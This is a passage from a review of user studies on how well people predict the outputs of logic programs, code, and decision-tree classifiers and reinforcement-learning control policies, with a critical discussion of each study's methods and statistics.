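The sub-rule seemed to help most with the great-grandparent program, but only among students who saw codes instead of names and answered the questions before being asked what the relation was. In that group, students who had the sub-rule scored about 1.6 points higher than those who didn't. Each side of the comparison had about ten students, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

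Schmid and colleagues don't report average times with and without the sub-rule, so we can't tell whether it slowed people down. Students spent about five minutes on the first program, including naming the relation, and got faster after that. Those who took longer on a program tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), so slow answers reflected difficulty more than care.

The grandfather results need extra caution. In the paper, the main rule of the version with `p1` is `p(X,Y) if p1(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)`, which makes X a parent of Y's father. This rule includes a grandmother on the father's side and leaves out a grandfather on the mother's side. The version without `p1` defines a grandfather correctly. If students saw the programs as printed, the two groups answered questions about different relations. This might explain why only 28 of the 78 students named this relation correctly, compared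 with 50 for grandparent.

The ancestor program was the hardest. It is recursive, meaning that one of its rules refers back to the relation it defines:

```
p(X,Y) if p1(X,Y)
p(X,Y) if p1(X,Z) and p(Z,Y)
```

To work out whether Jake is an ancestor of Sam, the reader finds that Jake is a parent of John and then has to check whether John is an ancestor of Sam. John is a parent of Harry, so the reader has to check Harry in the same way and finds that he is Sam's father. Jake also has a daughter, and a reader who tries her first has to follow her descendants before returning to John. Recursion is a plausible reason for the low score, but every student did this program last, so tiredness may have contributed.

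### Why a sub-rule might help here but not in a decision set

Meaningful names can't explain why the invented sub-rule seemed to help in the family programs. It was always called `p1`, even when the other relations had their ordinary names, and it seemed to help most when they had code names too. Meaningful names are still a possible reason in the decision sets, where a name like "windy" could stand for checking the news or coughing.

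Knowing the concept may be what helps. Students who could name the relation scored much higher. For grandparent, those who named it correctly scored 6.6 out of 7, against 5.0 for those who named it wrongly. In a pilot study with 16 stronger programmers, some wrote names next to `p` and `p1` before answering, without being told to. However, asking students in the main experiment to name the relation first did not generally improve their scores. Students who understood a program may have been better at both naming the relation and answering questions about it.

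The reuse of names doesn't explain much either. The decision sets used each name twice, the grandparent program uses `p1` twice, and the great-grandparent program uses it three times.

The length saved is a better explanation. Each generation in these programs can go through a father or a mother, and the version without `p1` needs a separate rule for every combination. For a relation that spans $k$ generations, the number of conditions is:

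$$\text{without } p1:\; k \times 2^k \qquad\qquad \text{with } p1:\; k + 2$$

With three generations, the sub-rule removes 19 of 24 conditions. But in the decision sets, "coughing or sleepy" fit on one line, so naming it saved a few words and added a line for the definition.

This would make a name worthwhile when the alternative is a long list of combinations. The evidence is weak, because it depends on one non-significant result, and students did well on the great-grandparent program overall even though about half of them had the eight-rule version. They may have noticed that the eight rules covered every combination of father and mother. The two sets of experiments may not conflict, because a sub-rule could make people both slower and more accurate. The clearest effect in the decision sets was on time, and the family programs provide evidence only about accuracy.

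### When learned rules teach people something

Muggleton and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, asked whether people could use machine-learned rules for a relation they could not have worked out themselves. They disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, in which pairs of substances had an "exothermic" reaction. From examples, an algorithm called Metagol learned four rules for this relation, none of which used an invented sub-rule.

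Twenty-two students first tried to find the rules from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The others averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they saw Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.2. Another 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first. They averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different from 5.2.

The size of the improvement is somewhat misleading because students could answer "don't know", which scored nothing, while guessing every answer would score about 3 on average. The initial score therefore partly reflects reluctance to guess. Even so, 5.2 is well above 3, so most of these students could apply rules they had failed to discover.

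Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with islands and resources instead of lines on a grid. Some participants saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that an algorithm had learned. They then chose moves in new positions, so the study measured how well they played, not how well they predicted the program's output.

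In ordinary noughts and crosses, the learned rule for winning in two moves is roughly as follows:

```
Make a move after which
  X has exactly two pairs, and
  O has no pairs.
```

A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. If X has two pairs, O can block only one, so X completes the other. A reader who didn't have the idea of a pair would have to check that X can win after every possible reply. If each player already has two marks on the board, testing one move for X this way means checking four replies by O and up to three further moves by X after each, or up to 12 sequences. A reader who knows what a pair is can instead make the move and look for two pairs on the resulting board.

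Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits, one on the complexity of the program's description and one on the execution stack, which holds the unfinished steps a person has to remember while carrying out the program. Compared with people who learned without help, people taught with rules inside this window did significantly better, and people taught with rules outside it did significantly worse.

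Some earlier work on chess endgames limited only the length of the description, allowing between five and nine rules for each definition. Under that limit, the eight-rule version of great-grandparent would be acceptable, and so would a very short rule that requires an enormous search. A limit on execution rules out such a search, and shortcuts such as counting pairs make it easier to stay within that limit.

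### What six lines of code add to a tree

This program counts how many steps the warehouse robot can take before its battery falls to 12% or below:

```
1  def drain(load):
2      return 2 if load else 1
3  steps = 0
4  while battery > 12:
5      battery = battery - drain(load)
6      steps = steps + 1
```

For a loaded robot with a 17% battery, the trace is:

| Test in line 4 | `drain(load)` | New battery | New `steps` |
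|---|---|---|---|
| 17 > 12: yes | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| 15 > 12: yes | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 13 > 12: yes | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 11 > 12: no | – | 11 | 3 |

In the robot's tree, the battery stays the same throughout the trace, and the reader only has to know which branch to take next. Here the battery changes, so the same test gives "yes" three times and then "no". At the function call in line 5, the reader also has to go back to line 2 and later return to finish the subtraction.

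The loop makes the number of steps in the trace depend on the input. A tree's longest path is visible on the page, but this loop runs 39 times for a loaded robot with a 90% battery. A reader who understands the loop can divide 78 by 2 instead of tracing each pass, so someone who gets the right output may not have traced the program.

### Nested tests, negation and loops

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, compared ways of writing the same short program. They recruited 220 professional programmers for an online game in which players worked out what a piece of code would print. Most of the programs checked whether a number was in one of several ranges, such as 0 to 10, 20 to 30 or 40 to 50. Each person received 11 to 15 programs, and a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each one, or 90 for the harder ones.

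The researchers could write this check as nested tests, which form a decision tree, or as one compound condition. Here the nested tests appear as a tree whose leaves are the digits that the program prints. In the two conditions below it, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or" and `!` means "not":

```
NESTED     x > 40?
           ├─ yes: x < 50?  yes: 1 / no: 2
           └─ no:  x > 20?
                   ├─ yes: x < 30?  yes: 3 / no: 4
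                   └─ no:  x > 0?
                           ├─ yes: x < 10?  yes: 5 / no: 6
                           └─ no:  7

COMPOUND   x>0 && x<10 || x>20 && x<30 || x>40 && x<50

NEGATED    !(x<0 || (x>10 && x<20) || (x>30 && x<40) || x>50)
```

The table gives the main results. The times come from people who answered both versions correctly, and the error rates from everyone who saw either version. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after the Bonferroni correction.

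| Change to the program | Mean time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nested tests → loop over the ranges | 17.8 → 40.5 s* | 21.3 → 38.7%* |
| Nested tests → compound condition | 19.5 → 21.2 s | 20.8 → 14.2% |
| Ranges in order → ranges split into two halves | 17.4 → 21.4 s* | 11.9 → 25.2%* |
| Compound condition → "not" around the gaps | 23.5 → 21.5 s | 8.2 → 16.2% |
| Compound condition → "not" around everything | 24.0 → 26.7 s | 8.2 → 35.5%* |
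| Ordinary loop → unusual start or end | 15.5 → 15.0 s | 22.5 → 38.5%* |
| Ordinary loop → counting down | 16.2 → 20.6 s* | 22.5 → 34.1% |

Ajami and colleagues found little difference between nested tests and compound conditions. In the simplest pair, 17.5% of answers were wrong for the nested version and 8.2% for the compound one. But the nested version could print seven different digits and the compound version only two, so a guess was much more likely to be right for the compound version. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed at random, about 20% did not know it for the nested version and 16% for the compound one.

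People were slower and made more mistakes when the ranges were split into halves, even though this produces a more balanced tree. This is surprising if path length matters most, because for four ranges the two nested versions have nine leaves each and the same average path length, about 3.6 tests. But the balanced version switches between "greater than" and "less than" less predictably, while the other goes through the ranges in order. A regular pattern may make a tree easier to follow even when the number of tests is the same.

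The negation results help to fill a gap left by the survey of animal trees, because the negations here were in the model itself rather than in the statements that people checked. The compound and fully negated conditions both contain six comparisons. For x = 25, the reader needs four of them in the compound condition and five in the negated one. That small difference is unlikely to explain why the error rate rose from 8% to 36%. In the negated version, the reader has to find that every part is false and then remember to reverse the result.

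The position of the negations mattered more than their number, so a designer who only counted them would choose the version that programmers got wrong more often. The version with a separate "not" for each of four parts had an error rate of 18%, about half that of the version with a single "not" around everything. As printed, the first part of the four-"not" version lacks brackets that it needs, so some of its recorded errors may have come from programmers who noticed the omission.

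The loops took longer partly because of what was inside them. One calculated the ends of each range from a counter and the other looked them up in a list, whereas the nested tests showed them directly. Ordinary loops in another part of the experiment took only about 16 seconds, so looping by itself doesn't have to be slow.

People took no longer to answer questions about loops with unusual bounds, but they made many more mistakes. Programmers usually start counting a list at 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first item. People probably saw a familiar-looking loop and assumed it had the usual bounds. Measuring only response time would have missed this problem, which is a reason to be careful with studies of rules and trees that found effects mainly on time.

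Structure affected errors more clearly here than in Lage and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy came before speed. The countdown may be one reason, although the tasks were also very different.

### How many values can people hold in mind?

*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) studied what happens when people have to remember the values of variables. Working memory is the short-term store people use to hold and manipulate information. The participants knew basic Python, and the researchers told them not to write anything down.

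In the first experiment, 15 people saw ten assignments such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then tried to recall the value of every variable. They remembered 6.5 values on average when the variables were letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns, but the difference was not significant. The nouns had nothing to do with the values, so a descriptive name like `battery` could still be easier to remember than `b`. Scores varied widely, and five of the 15 people averaged at least nine out of ten with both kinds of name.

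The second experiment added arithmetic. Fourteen people worked through programs of up to 11 lines, in which each line calculated a new variable from earlier ones and disappeared after they answered. They reached line 7.9 on average before making a mistake or finishing. Crichton and colleagues convert this into a capacity of 5.9 variables, which was not significantly lower than in the first experiment. With so few people, this is weak evidence that arithmetic doesn't affect memory. The conversion may also overestimate capacity, because each line uses only some of the earlier variables, so a person can continue after forgetting the others.

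The researchers classified 53 of the 101 mistakes as substitutions, in which people seemed to have mixed up two variables. Suppose x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13. The correct value of b − x is 6, and an answer of 7 counts as a substitution because it equals b − t. Substitutions typically happened later in the program than other mistakes, around line 7 instead of line 3 or 4. Overloaded memory would produce this pattern, but the classification method would also produce some of it. As variables accumulate, an arithmetic slip is more likely to match the result of another subtraction by chance, and seven variables allow 42 subtractions.

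People rarely have to trace a program whose earlier lines have vanished, so the third experiment let 12 people return to any line. Each line was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. In 45% of the trials, they started from the top and worked down, remembering values as they went. In the other 55%, they started from the last line and looked up the variables it used. Most people mainly used one approach.

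People who started from the end went back to each line 1.4 more times on average. Crichton and colleagues count these returns as memory errors, although people can also go back to a line deliberately to avoid memorising it. When the researchers put the calculations into functions and showed one function at a time, the two approaches no longer differed significantly in the number of returns.

None of these programs reassigned a variable or contained a loop or an `if`. In the robot program, by contrast, the reader has to replace 17 with 15 and then with 13, and could easily mistake an old value for the current one. A limit of about seven variables may therefore be too high for code that updates its variables, at least for someone tracing it without pen and paper.

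## Predicting the next action of a decision-tree control policy

A decision tree that steers a car or lands a spacecraft can look just like one that classifies animals, except that its leaves hold actions. Three studies gave people such a tree and one state of the environment, and asked which action the policy would take. In two studies, people answered faster with a tree than with a neural network, and in one of these they were also more accurate. The third study tested a single tree, and its questions don't match the tree in the paper. None of the studies varied a tree's size or shape, so they provide less evidence than the animal survey about what makes a tree hard to read.

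### How a policy becomes a tree

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more reward. These adjustments are small, and they work best on a model whose output changes smoothly. A tree's output changes in jumps. For example, moving the warehouse robot's first threshold from 1 m to 1.01 m leaves the action the same for most inputs but changes it completely for a few.

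One solution is to train a soft tree, also called a differentiable decision tree. Each test in it gives a probability instead of a yes or no:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m - b)}}$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are weights, $b$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the probability changes. The policy's output is an average of all the leaves, weighted by how likely the input is to reach each one. This is hard to trace by hand, so after training, researchers convert the policy into a hard tree. They keep only the input with the largest weight in each test, turn the probability into a yes or no, and give each leaf a single action.

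Converting soft tests to hard ones can change what the policy does. Suppose a soft test has weights of 2 on $x_1$ and 1 on $x_2$, with $b$ and $\alpha$ both equal to 1. The hard version is "$x_1$ > 0.5". If $x_1$ is 0.4 and $x_2$ is 3, the soft test gives "yes" with a probability of 94%, but the hard test gives "no".

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward changed when a tree's tests were made hard (yes-or-no) only after training. In cart-pole, a simple balancing task, the average reward barely changed, from 500 to 499.5. In a simulated moon landing, it fell from 97.9 to −88. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, avoided this problem by making the tests hard during training as well, so the algorithm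 improves the same tree that people later read.

The other approach is distillation, in which researchers train a neural network and fit a tree to its actions. The simplest way is to run the network, record each state and action, and fit the tree to these records as in ordinary classification. But once the tree is in control, a small mistake can take it to a state that the network never visited, for which it has no training examples. DAgger addresses this by running the tree, recording the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and refitting the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that DAgger generally produced better policies than copying the network's own runs.

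The 2022 driving paper compared these methods on keeping a simulated car in a curving lane:

| Policy | Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | – | 478 |
| Soft tree | 16 | 465 |
| Soft tree, hardened after training | 16 | −43,526 |
| Tree with hard tests throughout training | 16 | 374 |
| Distilled from the network's own runs | 256 | −359 |
| Distilled with DAgger | 16 | 395 |

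The distillation method affects how large a tree people have to read as well as how well the tree drives. The tree distilled with DAgger drove far better than the one distilled from the network's own runs and had one-sixteenth as many leaves.

### Balancing a pole

Silva and colleagues also tested their cart-pole policies on people. Each policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing.

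Fifteen people filled in an online questionnaire. Each received a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a neural network, and predicted each model's action in five states. They then rated how interpretable and usable the model was. The researchers had trained trees with 2 to 32 leaves, but the article's main text doesn't give the size of the tree participants used.

The researchers made the network's calculation easier and less frustrating by reducing its weights to binary values and leaving out the nonlinear steps between layers. This gave the network an advantage in the comparison. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

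Even so, people were significantly faster with the tree and the rule list, and rated both significantly higher. The article shows the times in a chart, and its Friedman test statistic indicates how consistent the difference was. The test compares the order of each person's times, and its highest possible value for 15 people and three models is 30. Silva and colleagues report 26, so nearly everyone's times must have come in the same order.

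The cart-pole study's main text doesn't report how many predictions were correct. This is a serious gap, because someone who misreads a tree quickly counts as efficient, and with only two actions, guessing gets about half the answers right. Friedler and colleagues' participants, who also had to follow numerical thresholds, got 23% of tree questions wrong. The cart-pole study provides good evidence that people work through a small tree faster than a small network and prefer using it, but it doesn't show that they can predict what the tree will do.

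### Leaves that hold a formula

The cart-pole tree chooses between two actions, but many machines need a controller that outputs a number, such as a steering angle. A tree with a fixed number in each leaf can produce only as many different outputs as it has leaves. Paleja and colleagues put a short formula in each leaf instead and called the result an interpretable continuous control tree.

One of their trees lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the angular velocity is above 0, the reader reaches this leaf:

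```
main engine  = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5
```

The outputs are 0.41 and 0.48 at an angle of 0.10 radians, and about 0.28 and −0.11 at 0.04 radians. Both angles lead to the same leaf, but the second output changes sign, so knowing the path through the tree isn't enough to predict the action.

A reader can trace the tests by comparing numbers, but the leaf requires multiplication and addition. If a path has $d$ tests and each formula uses $e$ inputs, the number of operations for two outputs is:

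$$d + 4e$$

Each output needs $e$ multiplications and $e$ additions or subtractions. The leaf above uses one input per formula, which makes 3 + 4 = 7 operations. The following table applies this count to the moon-landing trees in the 2022 paper, where an average reward above 200 counts as a successful landing:

| Inputs in each formula | Leaves | Operations per state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
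| None (fixed numbers) | 32 | 5 | 192 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 190 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 258 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 276 |
| All 8 | 8 | 35 | 301 |

The trees in the first two rows perform about equally well. Formulas with one input reduce the number of leaves from 32 to 8, which should help someone who wants to study the whole policy. But they add steps to predicting a single action, including multiplying decimals. If the results on classification trees carry over, the 32-leaf tree could be better for forward simulation, though none of these studies compared the two.

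*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes distilled programs whose tests combine several features of the state, so a reader has to calculate as well as compare at each step along the path. The paper concludes that humans can explain and edit these programs.

### Driving on a highway

The 2022 paper included only a plan for a user study. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out the study in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, with 34 people whose average age was 25. Participants calculated a policy's output from its parameters and a set of inputs.

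The policies controlled a car either on a model of Interstate 94 in Michigan or on a simulated multi-lane ring road. The highway policy has 19 inputs: the car's own position, speed and lane, plus the distance and speed of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each of four lanes. It has two outputs, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes.

Each participant worked with three models: a decision tree, the same rules written as a paragraph, and a neural network. For each model, they predicted two outputs in each of three states, so the highest possible score per model was six.

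On the highway, people were significantly more accurate (p < 0.05) and faster (p < 0.001) with the tree than with the network, and they rated the tree more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001). The researchers report the same pattern for the ring road. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure. The researchers give scores and times only in charts and don't state in the text how many answers people typically got right.

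The advantage over the network also depends on which models the researchers chose, and they don't specify this in their description of the user study. The highway trees in the paper have between two and eight leaves. The smallest highway network has 46 parameters, which a patient person could work through, but the largest has 71,426, which is too many. Beating the smallest network could mean something very different from beating the largest.

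Paleja and colleagues don't explain how close a numerical answer had to be to count as correct, a question that doesn't arise when people choose an animal's class from a menu. If the policy accelerates at 0.41, an answer of 0.4 is good enough for most purposes, but an answer of −0.4 from someone who found the right leaf and made a sign error would be dangerously wrong. Unless the experimenters allow a margin, a single score for correct answers treats a rounding error and a reversed direction alike. It also doesn't distinguish people who took a wrong branch from those who made an arithmetic mistake.

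Some of the other results are weak because the groups were small. Each of the 34 participants saw only one of the two roads, and the main analysis covers the highway, so it probably includes only about half of them. Half of the participants also saw a picture of the traffic. The picture did not significantly improve accuracy, which was slightly lower with it, but with perhaps eight or nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

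Practice didn't help either. People were fastest and most accurate on the first of the three states. The researchers suggest that participants got tired, or that the first state was easier because it came from early in the drive, when fewer cars were around. If the second explanation is right, the same policy could become harder to predict as a run goes on.

### Sixteen inputs without names

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested a tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The original policy is a neural network that receives four successive images of the screen. Part of the network compresses the images into 16 numbers, and the researchers fitted the tree to copy the network's actions using these numbers.

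The numbers are labelled only F1 to F16. A reader can't tell from a test such as "F13 ≤ 0.81" whether it concerns a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit, and the researchers acknowledge that the features lack clear meanings. As with Friedler and colleagues' artificial inputs, participants can't answer from what they already know. Someone watching the game can't use the tree to predict the next move, because they can see the ghosts but not the value of F13.

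Fifty people answered four questions about this one tree. The researchers recorded their predicted actions, response times and trust ratings from 1 to 5. The paper shows the results only in charts and gives no numbers for accuracy, time or trust in the text.

According to the paper, the questions are based on the printed Ms. Pac-Man tree. That tree's first test is "F13 ≤ 0.81", but each question gives values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader can't take the first step. Perhaps a missing feature is supposed to be zero, in which case all four questions start down the same branch. Even then, the values look wrong, because they go up to 24,553, whereas those in the paper's worked examples for this tree are all below 13. Participants may have seen an earlier tree built on different features. Unless the researchers publish that tree, nobody can check the correct answers or work out the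 path lengths.

Even with the right tree, high accuracy would show only that people can compare a few unnamed numbers with thresholds and follow the branches. It wouldn't show that the tree is easier to use than another model, because the study tested no other model. It also wouldn't show which features of the tree caused errors, because there were only four questions and they may differ in several ways at once. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but the paper contains no comparison that would show either was preserved.

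### The tree on the page and the policy in control

The trees printed in *ReShap* stop after three tests to fit on the page, but the reported rewards come from running the full trees in the games. Each endpoint of a printed tree shows the most common action for the states that reach it, though the full tree may split those states further.

In one worked example, the reader reaches a leaf that covers 76,141 recorded states. The network chose action 7 in 75,899 of them, so predicting "action 7" is right 99.7% of the time. Cutting the tree short therefore loses almost no accuracy at this leaf. It could lose much more at a leaf with a mixture of actions, but the printed trees show what percentage of the states at each leaf belong to the most common action.

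People's predictions can also be wrong when the network stays in control and the tree only explains it. In the moon-landing game, one distilled tree chose the same action as its network in 78% of states, so a person who traced that tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network in the other 22%. Qian and colleagues scored people against the tree, which measures whether they can read the tree. Testing whether they can predict the machine requires scoring them against whichever policy is running it.

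Agreement on individual actions also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. That tree earned only 46% of its network's reward, while a logistic regression that matched the same network less often, in 73% of states, earned 198%. The percentage of matching actions counts a harmless disagreement the same as one that crashes the lander.

### Seconds on a computer

Qian and colleagues write that their prediction task follows a protocol proposed in a 2025 paper by Kohler and colleagues. But that paper had no human participants. Its stated aim is to evaluate the interpretability of policies without people, because user studies are expensive.

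Kohler and colleagues rewrote policies as plain Python programs that carry out one operation at a time. Without this step, a computer could perform many multiplications at once, which would make a large network look almost as easy to trace as a small one. They used the time a computer took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one state, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These two measures follow Lipton's distinction between a tree's path length and its total size.

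Running time in this form is close to an operation count, and like an operation count it ignores how hard a step is for a person, such as multiplying a car's velocity by −30.830 in one of the paper's example policies. The researchers report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to understand than models with equations. This agreement supports the broad ranking of model types, but it doesn't show that a policy with half the running time takes a person half as long to work through, and it adds no new evidence about people reading control policies.

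### Classification with actions as labels

In all three human studies, the experimenters gave participants a state and asked them only to name the action. The task was therefore classification with actions as labels, and participants did not have to work out where the cart, car or Ms. Pac-Man would be a moment later.

This makes the earlier results on classifiers more relevant. There is no obvious reason an extra test on the path should take people less time when the leaf is labelled "push left" instead of "reptile". But control policies make each step different in ways that most of the classifier experiments didn't cover.

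Most tests in the animal trees asked a yes-or-no question, while a controller's tests usually compare numbers, often negative ones. In *ReShap*, one path through a moon-landing tree is:

```
vertical velocity ≤ −0.05?   yes
angular velocity ≤ 0.02?     yes
vertical velocity ≤ −0.1?    yes  →  fire main engine
```

A lander that is falling faster has a lower vertical velocity, because downward motion is negative. Someone who thinks of a fast descent as a high speed could easily take the wrong branch. The path also tests vertical velocity twice, which saves looking up another value, but the two thresholds are so similar that they might be confusing.

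The variables are also less familiar. Most people know whether a frog has feathers, but few can picture an angular velocity of 0.02 radians per second, so they are less likely to notice when a wrong branch has led them to an absurd action. An engineer who works with the machine every day might notice at once, but none of the three studies compared experts with beginners.

The choice of states also matters more. A policy can spend most of its time at a few leaves, so questions taken from a real run may nearly all have the same answer. Qian and colleagues' experiments include an extreme case, a Ms. Pac-Man policy that chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Its distilled tree is a single leaf with no tests, so anyone could predict it perfectly. For less extreme policies, the fair baseline is how often someone would be right by always naming the most common action, which can be far higher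 than the score from random guessing. Choosing states that reach every leaf equally often would better test whether people can read the tree, but it would give extra weight to situations that rarely occur when the policy runs.

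## A driving policy explained as a tree, a program or text

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed each of 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car in one of four formats and asked what the car would do next. People predicted best with a decision tree, but they rated a simply worded text as more useful. Both results depended partly on how much experience people had with computer science.

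### One policy in four formats

The car drives on a three-lane highway. Its policy is a complete tree with a depth of three, which Tambwekar and Gombolay took from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified for an earlier project. With two branches per test, such a tree has seven tests and eight leaves. Here is a smaller invented policy in the same four formats:

```
TREE
car ahead < 20 m?
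├─ yes: left lane free?   yes: MOVE LEFT / no: SLOW DOWN
└─ no:  in right lane?    yes: SPEED UP  / no: MOVE RIGHT

BASIC TEXT
If a car is less than 20 m ahead and the left lane is free, move
left. If a car is less than 20 m ahead and the left lane is not
free, slow down. If no car is less than 20 m ahead and the car is
in the right lane, speed up. If no car is less than 20 m ahead and
the car is not in the right lane, move right.

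Under this driving policy, when another car is close ahead, the car moves left if there is space and otherwise slows down. When the road ahead is clear, it speeds up if it is in the right lane and otherwise moves right.

PROGRAM
if car_ahead < 20:
    if left_lane_free: move_left()
    else:              slow_down()
else:
    if lane == RIGHT:  speed_up()
    else:              move_right()
```

If another car is 15 m ahead and the left lane is occupied, every version gives SLOW DOWN.

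### Predicting from a video

Tambwekar and Gombolay recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person only one format. Everyone first watched one of two one-minute videos of the car, one ending in a crash and the other at a finish line. The car followed the same policy in both. The four formats and two videos make eight groups, with about 29 people in each if the groups were equal.

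Participants then watched four eight-second clips. After each one, they chose the car's next set of actions from five options, including "none of the above", and rated their confidence. An option could combine several actions, such as moving right and speeding up. Later, they answered the same four questions with the explanation in front of them.

In the earlier highway study by Paleja and colleagues, participants received the policy's inputs directly. In this study, participants had to judge from a video how close the other cars were, so they could read the tree correctly and still give the wrong answer.

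Every group had an explanation in the second round, so part of any improvement could come from seeing the clips twice. That should affect all four formats about equally, though.

### Scores for each format

The researchers combined correctness and confidence into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{\text{after},i}\,\delta_{\text{after},i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{\text{before},i}\,\delta_{\text{before},i}$$

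Here $\delta$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). "Before" and "after" refer to the explanation. (The preprint, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, swaps the two in its definition of $\delta$, and the published article corrects this.)

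Suppose someone starts with two right and two wrong answers, all with a confidence of 0.6. Their first sum is 0. With the explanation, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, so their second sum is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and their score is 2.

Scores range from −8 to 8, but a person can get a positive score without answering any question correctly. Someone who gets every question wrong both times, but goes from extremely confident to not confident at all, moves from −4 to −0.8 and scores 3.2. Someone who is right and fully confident throughout scores 0. The number of correct answers is therefore a better measure of forward simulation.

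The article shows the average for each format only in charts, but its text gives these estimated differences, all statistically significant:

| Comparison | Extra correct answers out of 4, with the explanation | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree over modified text | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| Tree over basic text | 1.14 | – |
| Program over modified text | – | 1.41 |

More than one extra correct answer out of four is a large advantage. It is less clear whether the tree was better than the program. Subtracting the two score differences puts the tree about 1.1 points ahead. That is roughly twice the likely standard error, which is on the edge of significance.

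Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference between a tree and a paragraph, but their study was much smaller and could easily have missed an advantage of this kind.

One participant wrote that the tree helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which reports the same comment, confirms that the closest car was the most important factor. Some people may have guessed better just by knowing which car to watch, without tracing the tree to a leaf.

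### The format people rated as most useful

After making their predictions, participants filled in a survey about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust. They rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). They found the program significantly harder to use than the other three formats. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

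People therefore did not predict best with the format they rated most useful. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable than trees, but the only significant advantage over the tree that they describe is that people rated the modified text more useful. They report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text.

The ratings also measure preference only indirectly, because each participant saw only one format. The survey asked about the "explainable agent" as a whole, so people may have been rating the car's driving along with the explanation. Participants who saw a video of the car reaching the finish line had a significantly better attitude towards the agent than those who saw it crash, although which video they saw made no significant difference to their prediction scores.

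People sometimes prefer pictures when they compare explanations directly. In *Why? Why not? When?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) tested a visual tool for explaining an agent's behaviour, and all ten participants preferred it to text explanations. Several complained that the text was wordy or took too much effort. The modified text in the driving study was meant to be easy to read, so the two results may reflect the quality of the writing more than the merits of text in general.

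### Readers with and without computer science experience

Of the 231 participants, 46 reported some computer science experience. The more experience participants had, the worse the texts did relative to the tree and the program in prediction, and relative to the program in ratings. Some people with little programming experience found the program discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless".

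The tree probably led to better predictions than the modified text for people with and without experience, but by a larger margin for those with experience. Tambwekar and Gombolay write that people with little experience had better "relative prediction scores" with the text than with the tree. This sounds as if these people predicted better with the text, which the overall result makes very unlikely. About 80% of the sample had no experience. If the tree had not helped them more than the text did, the other 20% would have needed an advantage of 2.52 / 0.2 = 12.6 points, on a scale only 16 points wide, to produce the overall difference of 2.52 points.

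The average for a mixed sample can therefore be misleading about everyone in it. Suppose the tree's advantage over the modified text is 2 points for people without experience and 4.5 for people with it. A sample like this one would give an average of

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4.5 = 2.5$$

while a test on a company's own engineers would give 4.5. For ratings, the mix could even change which format comes first, because engineers might like a program that most other users find confusing.

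The evidence about experience is limited. Participants rated their own experience, and each format had only 11 or 12 experienced readers if they were evenly divided. The article's table of regression models doesn't list computer science experience as a significant factor in any model, so it is unclear which analysis produced the result.

Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners had no significant effect on predictions or ratings. Education was related to ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude, but the researchers don't report the direction.

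### A text about one decision

All four formats in the driving study described the whole policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead gave people a short text about a single decision. The researchers distilled an agent's policy into a decision tree with DAgger, then had a language model turn the conditions along the current state's path through the tree into an explanation.

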